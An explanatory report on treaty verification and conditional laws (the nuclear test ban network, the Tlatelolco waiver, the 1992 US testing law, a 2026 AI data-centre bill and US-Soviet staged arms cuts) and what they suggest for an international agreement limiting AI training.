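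The plan is for 321 stations using four technologies, plus 16 laboratories to analyse radioactive samples. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives how many the commission had certified as meeting its standards by the end of 2025.

| Type of station | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves through the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, as a supplement to the primary stations | 120 | 110 |
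| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles, and at half the stations also gases | 80 | 73 |
| Total | | 321 | 293 |

Some holdouts helped to build the network. The commission certified a Chinese infrasound station in 2025. Russia completed its 32 facilities in December 2023, a month after withdrawing its ratification, and still sends their data to Vienna. In return, every signatory has access to data from the whole network. India once offered four stations but has not signed the treaty, and the protocol still marks them "to be determined".

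The seismic stations in the treaty's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. About twenty stations recorded the first, in October 2006, although it had a yield of less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT and many of the network's stations were still unbuilt. Seismic waves can show that something exploded and where, but only radioactive material can prove that the explosion was nuclear. Two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected radioactive xenon. The network found none after the 2009 test. After the 2013 test, it took 55 days for a station in Japan to detect any.

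Floyd told Chernenko in the interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that the network can now detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. The Hiroshima bomb was about thirty times larger. The network's designers had aimed to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes. But the treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and Floyd conceded that the network will never detect those with a yield close to zero.

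The treaty provides on-site inspection for these, but nobody can use it until the treaty enters into force. A member could then request an inspection based on network data or its own intelligence. If the treaty's executive council approved it, a team could search the area for 60 days and, with the council's consent, for up to 70 more. Members would also have to answer formal questions about suspicious events within 48 hours. The United States accuses China of secret testing, China denies it, and no international body has the right to inspect.

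The commission can only rehearse inspections. In November 2026 it brought about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia to investigate an imaginary nuclear test, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). It had held two earlier exercises on this scale, in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Acronym thought that states could use provisional application to run and pay for the network, but doubted that it would give them authority to carry out real inspections.

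The network also has to be maintained while the holdouts delay. Japan warned in 1996 that it would not keep paying for the preparatory commission if entry into force took unreasonably long. Much of the equipment is ageing, and the commission's budget for 2026 and 2027 has no nominal growth. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that funding problems threatened the monitoring.

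Governments could likewise build a verification system for AI before any treaty was in force, but it would probably be less useful than the test ban's. The shock of a nuclear test crosses borders whether or not the testing state cooperates, so much of the monitoring can be done from outside that state. A satellite may show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a forbidden model. An AI agreement would therefore depend more on access to sites, and under the test ban treaty, on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

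### The Tlatelolco waiver

Latin American governments had found a way to keep holdouts from blocking a treaty in 1967. The Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons from the region, and its conditions for entry into force were in some ways harder to meet than the test ban's. Every state in the region had to ratify and conclude an inspection agreement with the IAEA. Every nuclear-armed state and every outside power with territory in the region also had to accept a separate protocol. But Article 28 let a state waive all these conditions for itself and be bound by the treaty without waiting for the rest.

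In February 1969, Ecuador and Bolivia each declared that it "wholly waives" the requirements for itself, according to the United Nations' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1969). The United Nations recorded a similar declaration from Costa Rica that August. By January 1989 the treaty was in force for 23 states, according to Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*, although the region had not yet met the full conditions. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean have now ratified.

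A state with no reason to fear its neighbours gave up little by going first. A more cautious state could ratify and keep the conditions for entry into force. Brazil did so in 1968 and Chile in 1974, so the treaty did not bind either of them. Argentina signed but did not ratify. Argentina and Brazil distrusted each other's nuclear programmes, and they settled the matter between themselves, with mutual inspections from 1991. In 1994 Argentina, Brazil and Chile brought the treaty into force for themselves. Cuba was the last state to ratify, in 2002.

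The waiver therefore did not win over Argentina and Brazil, the two states that mattered most, but it let the others build a working treaty that the two could join once relations between them had improved. The drafters also included an incentive to complete the membership. Under Article 4 of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (University of Oslo), the ban at first covers only the members' own territory and extends to a large area of the surrounding oceans only when everyone has met the conditions.

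An AI treaty with such a waiver would probably take effect first in states that train no leading models. Inspectors could start work in those states while the United States and China ratified but kept their conditions, so that neither had to stop before the other. The central limit would still depend on the two largest developers, but a third state could not block it.

### Did the 44-state rule defeat the treaty?

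With a lower threshold, the test ban could have entered into force long ago. Russia was the 58th state to ratify, in mid-2000, so the treaty probably reached 65 ratifications within about a year. By 2002 it had 94, according to Alnilin, well above the 75 in Ramaker's proposal. Its members could have had an inspectorate with legal powers for more than twenty years.

These figures make a treaty based on a simple count of ratifications look stronger than it would have been, because the states that ratified knew that the treaty would not bind them until the United States, China and India had joined. That made little difference to most of them, which had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It probably mattered a great deal to Russia, which had fought against a waiver. Without Russia, a treaty based on a simple count would have bound Britain, France and many states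 that nobody suspected of testing. Its inspectors could not have entered China or North Korea, since neither would have been a party. The 44-state rule gave India a grievance, but the US Senate rejected the treaty for other reasons.

So the rule has done less harm than the thirty-year delay suggests, provided that states refrain from testing anyway, and they mostly have. States conducted more than 2,000 tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since, all the confirmed ones by India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed. How much of this restraint the treaty produced is less clear. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, when Congress restricted testing by law, but negotiations on the treaty began only in 1994. France and China are better evidence of its influence, since both carried out their last tests in 1996 and signed that September.

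The established nuclear powers also gave up fairly little by not testing, because they already had data from earlier tests and could maintain their weapons without further testing. A country that stopped training larger AI models might lose a commercial and military lead, so countries may be less willing to observe an AI treaty that never entered into force.

The existing restraint is also not very secure in law. Floyd argues that a state accepts the treaty's purpose by signing it. But under the Vienna Convention, a signatory can end its duty to respect that purpose by announcing that it will not join, and a state that has ratified could argue after thirty years that the treaty's entry into force has been unduly delayed. The draft declaration of 2025 acknowledged that national moratoria on testing lack the permanent and binding effect of a treaty in force. In late 2025 both the United States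 and Russia threatened to resume testing. Russia says it will do so only if the United States tests first, which makes its moratorium a reciprocal commitment, but Russia itself decides whether the United States has tested.

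## National laws that depend on what other states do

A legislature can make an ordinary statute depend on what other states do, without waiting for a treaty. The United States did this with nuclear testing in 1992, four years before the test ban treaty opened for signature, and a bill introduced in Congress in March 2026 would do something similar with AI hardware. The statute can delay a limit until other states are bound, or impose it from a fixed date and let it lapse if another state does what the law forbids at home.

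### The American testing law of 1992

In 1992 the House of Representatives voted to halt US nuclear tests for one year unless the former Soviet Union tested. The Senate Appropriations Committee preferred to let the President approve tests for safety reasons. On 3 August Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, offered a replacement whose co-sponsors included the Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell.

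Hatfield's text, printed in the Congressional Record, barred the United States from testing before 1 July 1993. It then allowed up to 15 tests through 30 September 1996, mostly of warheads fitted with new safety features, after the President had reported his plans and given Congress 90 days to block them. After that date, it banned all underground tests. The President's reports also had to include a plan for achieving a multilateral test ban by then.

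Hatfield's text made the final ban unconditional, but Congress added an exception before President George H. W. Bush signed the law that October. The ban applies "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", at which point "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2025).

The House had made its halt depend on one rival, but under the enacted exception a test by any state would lift the ban. The law did not require the President to find that a test had taken place, nor did it restore the ban if the testing stopped.

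The United States never used the 15 tests. President Bill Clinton continued the moratorium in 1993, and the last American test was in September 1992. The test ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, six days before the deadline.

### What India's tests did to the ban

India held five underground nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan claimed six later that month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*. Under the plain wording of the 1992 law, India's first test ended the American testing ban on 11 May, about nineteen months after the ban took effect. India and Pakistan then each declared a moratorium on testing, but this did not restore the American ban.

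The sentence is still in federal law. The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025) records that Congress rewrote the section in 2013 and moved it to another part of the code on 18 December 2025. Congress kept the sentence's wording both times, including the 1996 date, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then. This weighs against the argument that the ban must have revived because Congress would not re-enact a ban that forbids nothing. The Congressional Research Service describes the current American moratorium as voluntary.

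For 28 years, the United States has refrained from testing nuclear weapons even though no statute requires it to. Presidents were allowed to test once the ban was lifted, but they saw little reason to, and successive administrations continued to observe the test ban treaty's standard. Since 1993, the weapons laboratories have maintained the warheads with computer models and *subcritical* experiments, in which no self-sustaining chain reaction occurs. In 2024, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, said the country had "no technical reasons" to test.

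The United States also has more to lose than its rivals if every country resumes nuclear testing. It conducted more than 1,000 tests before it stopped, compared with 715 by Russia and 45 by China. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argued in November 2025 that renewed American testing would let Russia and China catch up.

This complicates the case for copying the 1992 law. The restraint continued even though the condition had failed by 1998, so the condition can't explain why it lasted. A leading AI developer would probably not have the same reason for restraint, because further training extends its lead, whereas further testing would have narrowed the American lead.

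### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Trump posted that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had ordered the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for nuclear tests. CNN reported confusion inside the agency, where one source said nobody had seen the order coming. Three days after the post, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "noncritical explosions", not nuclear ones, according to Fortune (2025).

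Other officials suggested something larger. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an undersecretary of state, said Trump had meant Russian and Chinese tests that broke their own moratoria, and he accused China of an explosive test on 22 June 2020. His colleague Christopher Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded it and that there was very little chance it was anything but an explosion. But Robert Floyd, whose organisation oversees the station, said it had detected two very small events that day, which were too weak to identify their cause with confidence.

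The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, interprets the new policy as an attempt at reciprocity but points out that nobody has specified what the United States would match. If it matched very small *supercritical* experiments, which do produce a chain reaction, the yield might reach the equivalent of two kilograms of TNT. Matching the alleged 2020 test would mean a yield of about ten tons by Yeaw's estimate, some 5,000 times as much.

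The 1992 law names no one to settle a dispute over whether a test took place. Nobody needed to in 1998, when tests by India and Pakistan lifted the statutory ban, because both governments announced them. If neither country had tested, the dispute over the 2020 event could have decided whether the ban still stood. A forbidden AI training run would be more like the 2020 event, with an accusation, a denial and data that experts interpret differently.

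The United States does not appear to have held an explosive nuclear test since Trump's post. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives under the Nevada desert, which NNSA (2026) described as a non-nuclear experiment to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that the explosives sat in a large cavity about 300 metres down because a cavity muffles the shock, which could help a state hide a test. The newspaper added that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests.

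Reciprocity could also encourage restraint. In 2023 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) said it was open to an arrangement for states to bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments and confirm that no chain reaction had taken place. Each state would then have more than the other's word to justify its own restraint.

### The data-centre bill of 2026

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, backed it in the House. The bill has two operative parts, a moratorium on the construction of AI data centres and an export ban, though news reports often describe it as a single moratorium. Only the export ban depends on what other states do.

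Section 3 would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres from the day the bill became law. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts that are built for very dense or liquid-cooled servers. The halt would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, sharing the economic gains with workers and protecting the communities around data centres. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the halt, so a company could not claim in court that the conditions had already been met.

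China's actions would not affect the length of the moratorium. The moratorium would not stop AI development either, since companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

Section 4 would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work elsewhere, to any country without laws "comparable to the laws described" in the moratorium section. This is a condition about foreign law, and it has some odd consequences:

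- The United States has not passed the laws in question itself. Other countries would have to match a description of future American legislation, down to union jobs at data centres and a local veto over each site.
- The test concerns safeguards and not whether a country has stopped building. A country with all the safeguards could buy American chips and build as much as it liked while construction in the United States was frozen. One that had banned every new data centre but had no rules on union labour might get no chips.
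- The bill has no procedure for deciding which laws are comparable, and it asks only whether they are in effect, not whether anyone enforces them.
- The export ban has no end date, so it would continue after the American moratorium ended.

Congress has written this kind of test more carefully before. A 1989 law bans shrimp caught in ways that harm sea turtles unless the President certifies each year that the exporting country has a protection programme comparable to the American one. It also lets the President compare how many turtles each country's boats catch. The data-centre bill does not name a certifier, set a date or require a comparison of results.

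The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the export ban as a way to stop countries from racing to be first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet. The bill's findings cite Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Anthropic head Dario Amodei as supporters of a slowdown. Both had said they would want one if other countries slowed down too, but the moratorium contains no such condition.

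Opponents focus on that gap. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called a moratorium a "surrender flag" to China, and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed and refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China" (Daly 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). The export ban only partly answers the objection. It would cover China (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*), but the United States already withholds its best chips from Chinese buyers. The bill would cut off the second-tier chips they can still get under licence, and China could keep building with its own chips.

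The sponsors could have avoided the objection by having the moratorium take effect only once China adopted one too, but that would have given the Chinese government control over an American law whose purposes are largely domestic. Stopping a data centre that would raise electricity bills in Virginia helps the people who pay those bills, whatever China does. The case for making a law depend on other states' actions is much stronger when the aim is to prevent a dangerous system from being built anywhere.

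The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. It had 20 co-sponsors by early November, all Democrats, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an article hostile to the bill. On 11 November Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal data-centre moratorium (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*).

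Both versions will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. They would find more allies, because Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But if Trump vetoed the bill, an override would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone voted, and many Democrats oppose a moratorium. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan openings on several AI questions but considers the scope and timing of any laws uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

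### Other AI bills

No other prominent American bill makes a limit on AI depend on foreign law or a treaty. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause work on AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new federal department was running and had issued its rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, mentions international agreements only as something the United States should pursue. The bill would bind American developers even if no other state followed.

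The AI OVERWATCH Act, a U.S. bill on chip exports, names countries of concern, including Iran, North Korea and Russia. The text published by Congress lets the Secretary of State add certain others by published notice. A list of names is easier to administer than a test of whether a country has comparable laws, but it gives a listed country no reason to adopt safeguards, since doing so would not take it off the list.

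No bill outside the United States appears to make the start of a limit on AI development depend on another country's law or on a treaty. Such conditions are more common in taxation, where several governments have passed digital taxes that they promised to withdraw under an international agreement.

### May Congress let a foreign event decide?

In 1813, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that a law that starts when the President says so unlawfully transfers legislative power, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The case involved a conditional law and two foreign rivals.

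In 1810, Britain and France were at war and both were seizing neutral American ships, so Congress offered each a bargain. If one stopped violating American neutral trade and the other did not follow within three months, an expired ban on imports would revive against the one that refused. The President was to declare by proclamation that a country had stopped. President James Madison proclaimed in November 1810 that France had revoked its decrees, the ban revived against Britain the following February, and officials seized British goods aboard a ship called the *Aurora*. The owner argued that Congress had given Madison the power to make law. In *The Brig Aurora*, the Supreme Court held that Congress could revive the ban either outright or conditionally.

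The Court was probably right about the Constitution, but the law had taken effect because Madison wrongly trusted a conditional French promise. The French foreign minister had written that the decrees would lapse, on the understanding that Britain would revoke its own orders or that the United States would make Britain respect American rights. The French went on seizing American ships, and by the time the Court ruled, the United States and Britain were at war.

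The Court went further in *Field v. Clark* (1892). Under a tariff law of 1890, sugar, coffee and several other goods entered free of duty, but the President had to end duty-free entry for any country whose duties on American products he considered unequal and unreasonable. The Court agreed that Congress may not delegate its legislative power, but upheld the law because Congress had fixed the duties in advance and left the President only to "ascertain and declare the event" that would bring them into force. That description understated the President's discretion, since he had to judge whether a country's duties were unreasonable, not just whether they existed.

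*J. W. Hampton* (1928) also allowed the President some say over a law's content. Congress had told him to adjust import duties by up to half to offset differences between American and foreign production costs, and he had raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Court approved because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. That is still the test, and the Court applied it in 2025 when it upheld a federal fund for telephone and internet service.

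Lawyers call statutes of this kind *contingent legislation*. A limit on AI training that took effect when the President certified that China was bound by an equal limit would fit easily within this doctrine, provided that Congress set the limit and defined the triggering event. The comparable-laws test in the data-centre bill would leave more to the executive, although courts have accepted vaguer standards. The President's finding could still be wrong, and courts seldom overrule a president's judgment about what a foreign government has done.

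### An invented clause for AI training

The clause below is an illustration. It does not come from any bill.

> (a) While this limit is in effect, no person subject to United States jurisdiction may train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations. (b) The limit takes effect at the same moment as an equal limit on China under an international agreement, if the President has certified to Congress that, throughout the previous 90 days, the agreement's inspectors had access to every known data centre above 5 megawatts in both countries. (c) The President must base the certification on a written report by the inspectors and must give Congress that report and the intelligence agencies' assessment of it. (d) If the President finds, on evidence of the same kinds, that China has exceeded the limit or has refused the inspectors access for more than seven days, the limit is suspended for 90 days. The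 President may renew the suspension only with a new finding. (e) No act by any other state suspends the limit.

The training-compute threshold in (a) has a precedent in S. 2938, a Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI. According to Congress Docket, the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The agreement to cap training runs in (b) might resemble the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), although that draft goes further and aims to halt the development of superintelligence.

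**Which states must be bound.** The limit depends only on China being bound, so no third country can block it or end it, as India ended the American ban on nuclear testing. American developers could not avoid the limit by renting foreign data centres, because it applies to them wherever they work. But companies in other countries, such as France or the UAE, could still train larger models and overtake them. Adding those countries to the condition would address this, but would also give each of them a veto over the limit.

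The President certifies that the law's condition has been met. Like Madison, he might certify too readily because he wanted the policy to start. A president who preferred to keep racing could never certify, and a court would be unlikely to make him. Congress could remove this discretion by having the limit start on the inspectors' report alone, but that would let an international body bring an American criminal law into force, which is legally riskier than anything the Court approved in the three cases.

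Under (c), the President cannot rely on a letter from the other government as evidence. The 5-megawatt line also matters, because it limits how quickly an uninspected site could complete a large run. If a data centre draws 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time, a site just below 5 megawatts would need more than two years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the line were 20 megawatts, the size used in the data-centre bill, a site just below it would need about seven months. The word "known" weakens the clause, since inspectors can only visit sites that somebody has declared or found.

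**When the limit starts.** If each country passed a law that took effect only once the other's limit had, neither law would take effect. The clause avoids this by having both limits start at the same moment. It also requires inspections first, so the agreement would need an opening stage of at least 90 days in which inspectors work and nobody has to stop. Developers would use that time to finish large runs. With 100,000 chips of the kind just described, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29 days, so a company could complete three in the 90 days. The agreement might need a temporary freeze on new runs of that size to prevent this.

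A single foreign test ended the 1992 nuclear testing ban for good. Here, a Chinese violation suspends the American limit for 90 days. The limit then returns unless the President makes a new finding, so China has a reason to resume compliance. Suspension cannot undo the violation, so if inspectors took two months to establish that a 29-day training run had taken place, China would already have the model, and American developers would have gained only the right to catch up. Congress could narrow the response by raising the American limit only to the size of the Chinese run, which would give "on an equal basis" a definite meaning.

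The agreement would have to permit the same suspension as the American statute. Suspending a rule under American law does not release the United States from its international obligations, and general treaty law normally requires a state to give three months' notice before suspending a treaty over a breach. An American company could therefore obey the statute while its government violated the agreement. China would also have to consider the risk of repeal, because a later Congress and president could remove the clause by ordinary legislation, regardless of what China had done.

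## US and Russian nuclear arms limits: cuts in stages, with inspections

The right to suspend a limit after a violation does little to protect a state that has already destroyed its weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in the late 1980s, when they moved from capping their nuclear arsenals to cutting them. Neither trusted the other, and whichever cut first risked falling behind. So under their treaties of 1987 and 1991, both cut in stages with the same deadlines, and each side's inspectors checked what the other had destroyed.

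### The INF Treaty

President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. The treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the launchers, within three years (U.S. State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, 1987).

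The two governments exchanged data before they had to cut anything. Each signed a list of its missiles, launchers and bases as of 1 November 1987 and updated it within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force. Inspectors then had 60 days to visit the sites and count the missiles and launchers. Without this baseline, an inspector who found a missile in 1990 could not have told whether it was awaiting destruction or had been hidden.

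Each side had to eliminate its shorter-range missiles within 18 months and those with ranges above 1,000 kilometres in two phases. After 29 months, each could keep only enough of the longer-range missiles to carry 200 warheads, and after three years it could keep none. The Soviet Union had to cut far more because its SS-20 missile carried three warheads. Under the treaty's counting rules, it began with roughly 2,200 warheads in this class, compared with 677 for the United States. The equal ceiling required it to give up about nine-tenths of these warheads before either side had to give up its last 200. If one side had then refused to eliminate its remaining missiles, the other could have kept its own.

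The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in all, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that they did not have to destroy the warheads and could adapt them for other weapons. An inspector can count missiles and watch a crew cut them up, but warheads are small, and neither government wanted the other's experts to examine their design.

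The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | When | What inspectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 to 90 days after entry into force | Checked the declared numbers at each site |
| Elimination | Throughout the cuts | Watched the other side destroy its missiles and launchers |
| Close-out | Within 60 days of a site's scheduled closure | Confirmed that missile work there had stopped |
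| Short-notice | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for five | Visited a declared or former site of their choice |
| Factory monitoring | Up to 13 years | Watched the gates of one plant in each country around the clock |

American inspectors carried out or hosted more than 230 inspections in the treaty's first year, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. A joint commission in Geneva wrote the inspection procedures after the treaty was signed and kept adjusting them. The U.S. State Department counted 26 meetings and 16 amendments over 13 years.

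The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and monitored what came out of it.

Inspectors could visit only sites on the lists. To look for undeclared missiles, each country used satellites and other remote sensors, which diplomats call *national technical means*. Article XII forbade each party to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal things from them, a rule both had first accepted in their 1972 arms treaties. Since satellites cannot see through roofs, the treaty also allowed up to six requests a year for a display at a base for mobile intercontinental missiles. The host had six hours to open the roofs and bring the missiles outside, where they had to stay in view for twelve hours.

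Verification still had gaps. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, which the Soviet Union had supplied and left out of its data. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty. The ban was permanent, but the inspections ended in 2001, as the text provided, so neither country had the right to inspect the other under the treaty when the United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States withdrew in August 2019.

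### START I: equal steps over seven years

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, extended the method to long-range missiles and heavy bombers. FAS's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* describes "specific, equal interim levels" that each side had to reach by the end of each phase. Under the treaty text in NTI's *START I Treaty*, each side could have no more than 2,100 delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) by the first deadline, 36 months after entry into force.

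| | Delivery vehicles | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| United States, September 1990 | 2,246 | 10,563 |
| Soviet Union, September 1990 | 2,500 | 10,271 |
| Limit after three years | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| Limit after five years | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| Limit after seven years | 1,600 | 6,000 |

These steps limited what either side could gain by stopping early. If both had reached 9,150 warheads and only one had gone on to 7,950, the other would have had 1,200 more warheads, or about 15%. With a single deadline, a Soviet government that made no cuts while the United States cut to 6,000 would have ended up with about 70% more warheads. A wary government could avoid even the smaller risk by spreading its cuts over the phase and slowing down if the inspection reports and data on the other side looked wrong.

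The largest cut came last, and a side that broke the agreement at that stage could have kept about a third more weapons than the other. But by then each side would have had five years of inspections to learn from.

The Soviet SS-18, which carried ten warheads and was the missile the Americans feared most, had its own timetable. In a side letter, the Soviet Union promised to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers every year for seven years, according to PNND, a parliamentarians' disarmament network. The yearly quota halved the force of 308 launchers and kept Moscow from leaving these cuts until the end.

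Cutting in stages protected each side mainly against the other openly stopping its cuts. It did less against a state that destroyed its declared missiles on time while secretly building others, so the two sides relied on inspections to guard against that. Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness* counts 16 types of inspection and 152 types of notification, with a full exchange of data every six months. American accounts usually give 12 types of inspection, plus the monitoring of factories. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors saw their shapes but not their designs. The two sides also had to share the radio signals from most missile tests.

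Nuclear deterrence can survive small errors in such a system. A country with 7,950 warheads can still destroy one with 9,150, so a country that cheated undetected would have gained little useful advantage. A state that has paused AI development may not have that protection if a rival's single hidden training run produces a much stronger system. Destroyed missiles also take years to replace, while idle chips can be switched back on in a day. The stages in the draft US-China agreement on superintelligence would have to account for both differences.

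START I took more than three years to enter into force. According to NTI, a US group that works on nuclear threats, the two sides exchanged data soon after the signing and inspected missiles' technical characteristics before the treaty took effect. Each side already knew a good deal about the other's arsenal when the cuts became compulsory.

The break-up of the Soviet Union in December 1991 caused the delay, because it left strategic weapons in Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. All four joined START I through a protocol signed in Lisbon in May 1992, and the three smaller states promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and give up the weapons on their soil. Russia's parliament then made its ratification depend on their doing so. Ukraine's parliament argued for more than two years, and the United States and Russia rejected its first attempt at ratification because of its reservations.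 Ukraine finally joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994, in return for security assurances and other help. START I took effect the same day, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, and the parties completed the cuts by the deadline seven years later.

This treaty-contingent commitment worked partly because the United States and Russia both wanted the condition met and had something to offer the country holding out.

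### SALT II: limits that neither side had ratified

The United States and the Soviet Union had also kept to limits with no treaty in force. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) in June 1979. It set a ceiling of 2,400 delivery vehicles, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and it never voted.

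Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1982 he said that the United States would do nothing to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. This commitment was almost purely reciprocal, and it had some effect. In 1985 the US Navy began dismantling an older missile submarine so that a new one would not put the country over one of the limits.

The Soviet Union had about 2,500 delivery vehicles when it signed and never came down to either ceiling. Mutual restraint led it to scrap older weapons as it added new ones, which kept the total roughly level but did not produce the cuts.

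Each side could count silos and submarines by satellite, but there were no inspections. The United States accused the Soviet Union of encrypting its missile-test signals and of developing a second new type of intercontinental missile where the treaty allowed one. Moscow said the missile was a permitted modernisation. No one had authority to settle the dispute, so Reagan acted on the American view of it. He announced in May 1986 that the United States would no longer be guided by the limits, and in November it exceeded one of them by deploying another bomber with cruise missiles.

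### The exchange of cuts in 1991

Five years later the two governments made large cuts without a draft treaty. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield use, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He took 450 intercontinental missiles off alert, three years before START I required anything, and asked the Soviet Union to respond.

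Gorbachev responded on 5 October, eight days later, with similar promises on artillery, short-range missiles and ships, and took 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. A second exchange followed in January 1992 between Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia. Americans call these announcements the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

Bush's offer did not formally depend on a Soviet reply. He wanted the Soviet Union to collect its scattered tactical weapons before the country broke up, and Gorbachev had the same reason to collect them. The American military had little use for nuclear artillery after the Soviet retreat from Eastern Europe. Both leaders cared more about speed than verification, and START I had taken nine years to negotiate.

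The drawback was that nobody could confirm the result. Satellite images and visits could show that bombers had left their alert stations, but not how many shells a storage bunker held. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ran from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000, so even an accurate count of the warheads destroyed would not have shown how many remained. Both governments withdrew and dismantled thousands of weapons. US officials later said Russia had not kept all its promises, but they could not prove it without an agreed baseline or a right of inspection.

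### START II and the missile-defence agreements

START II, which Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have cut deployed strategic warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 on each side. It would also have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, the core of Russia's force. It never took effect, largely because Russia tied it to a different treaty.

That was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which prohibited nationwide defences against long-range missiles. The connection made military sense because if the United States built such defences, they might stop what was left of a smaller Russian force after an American first strike.

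In September 1997 officials signed a package of agreements in New York. One gave both sides more time to carry out START II. Others settled which former Soviet republics were parties to the ABM Treaty and which short-range defences it allowed. The Arms Control Association says the package was meant partly to improve START II's chances of ratification in Russia.

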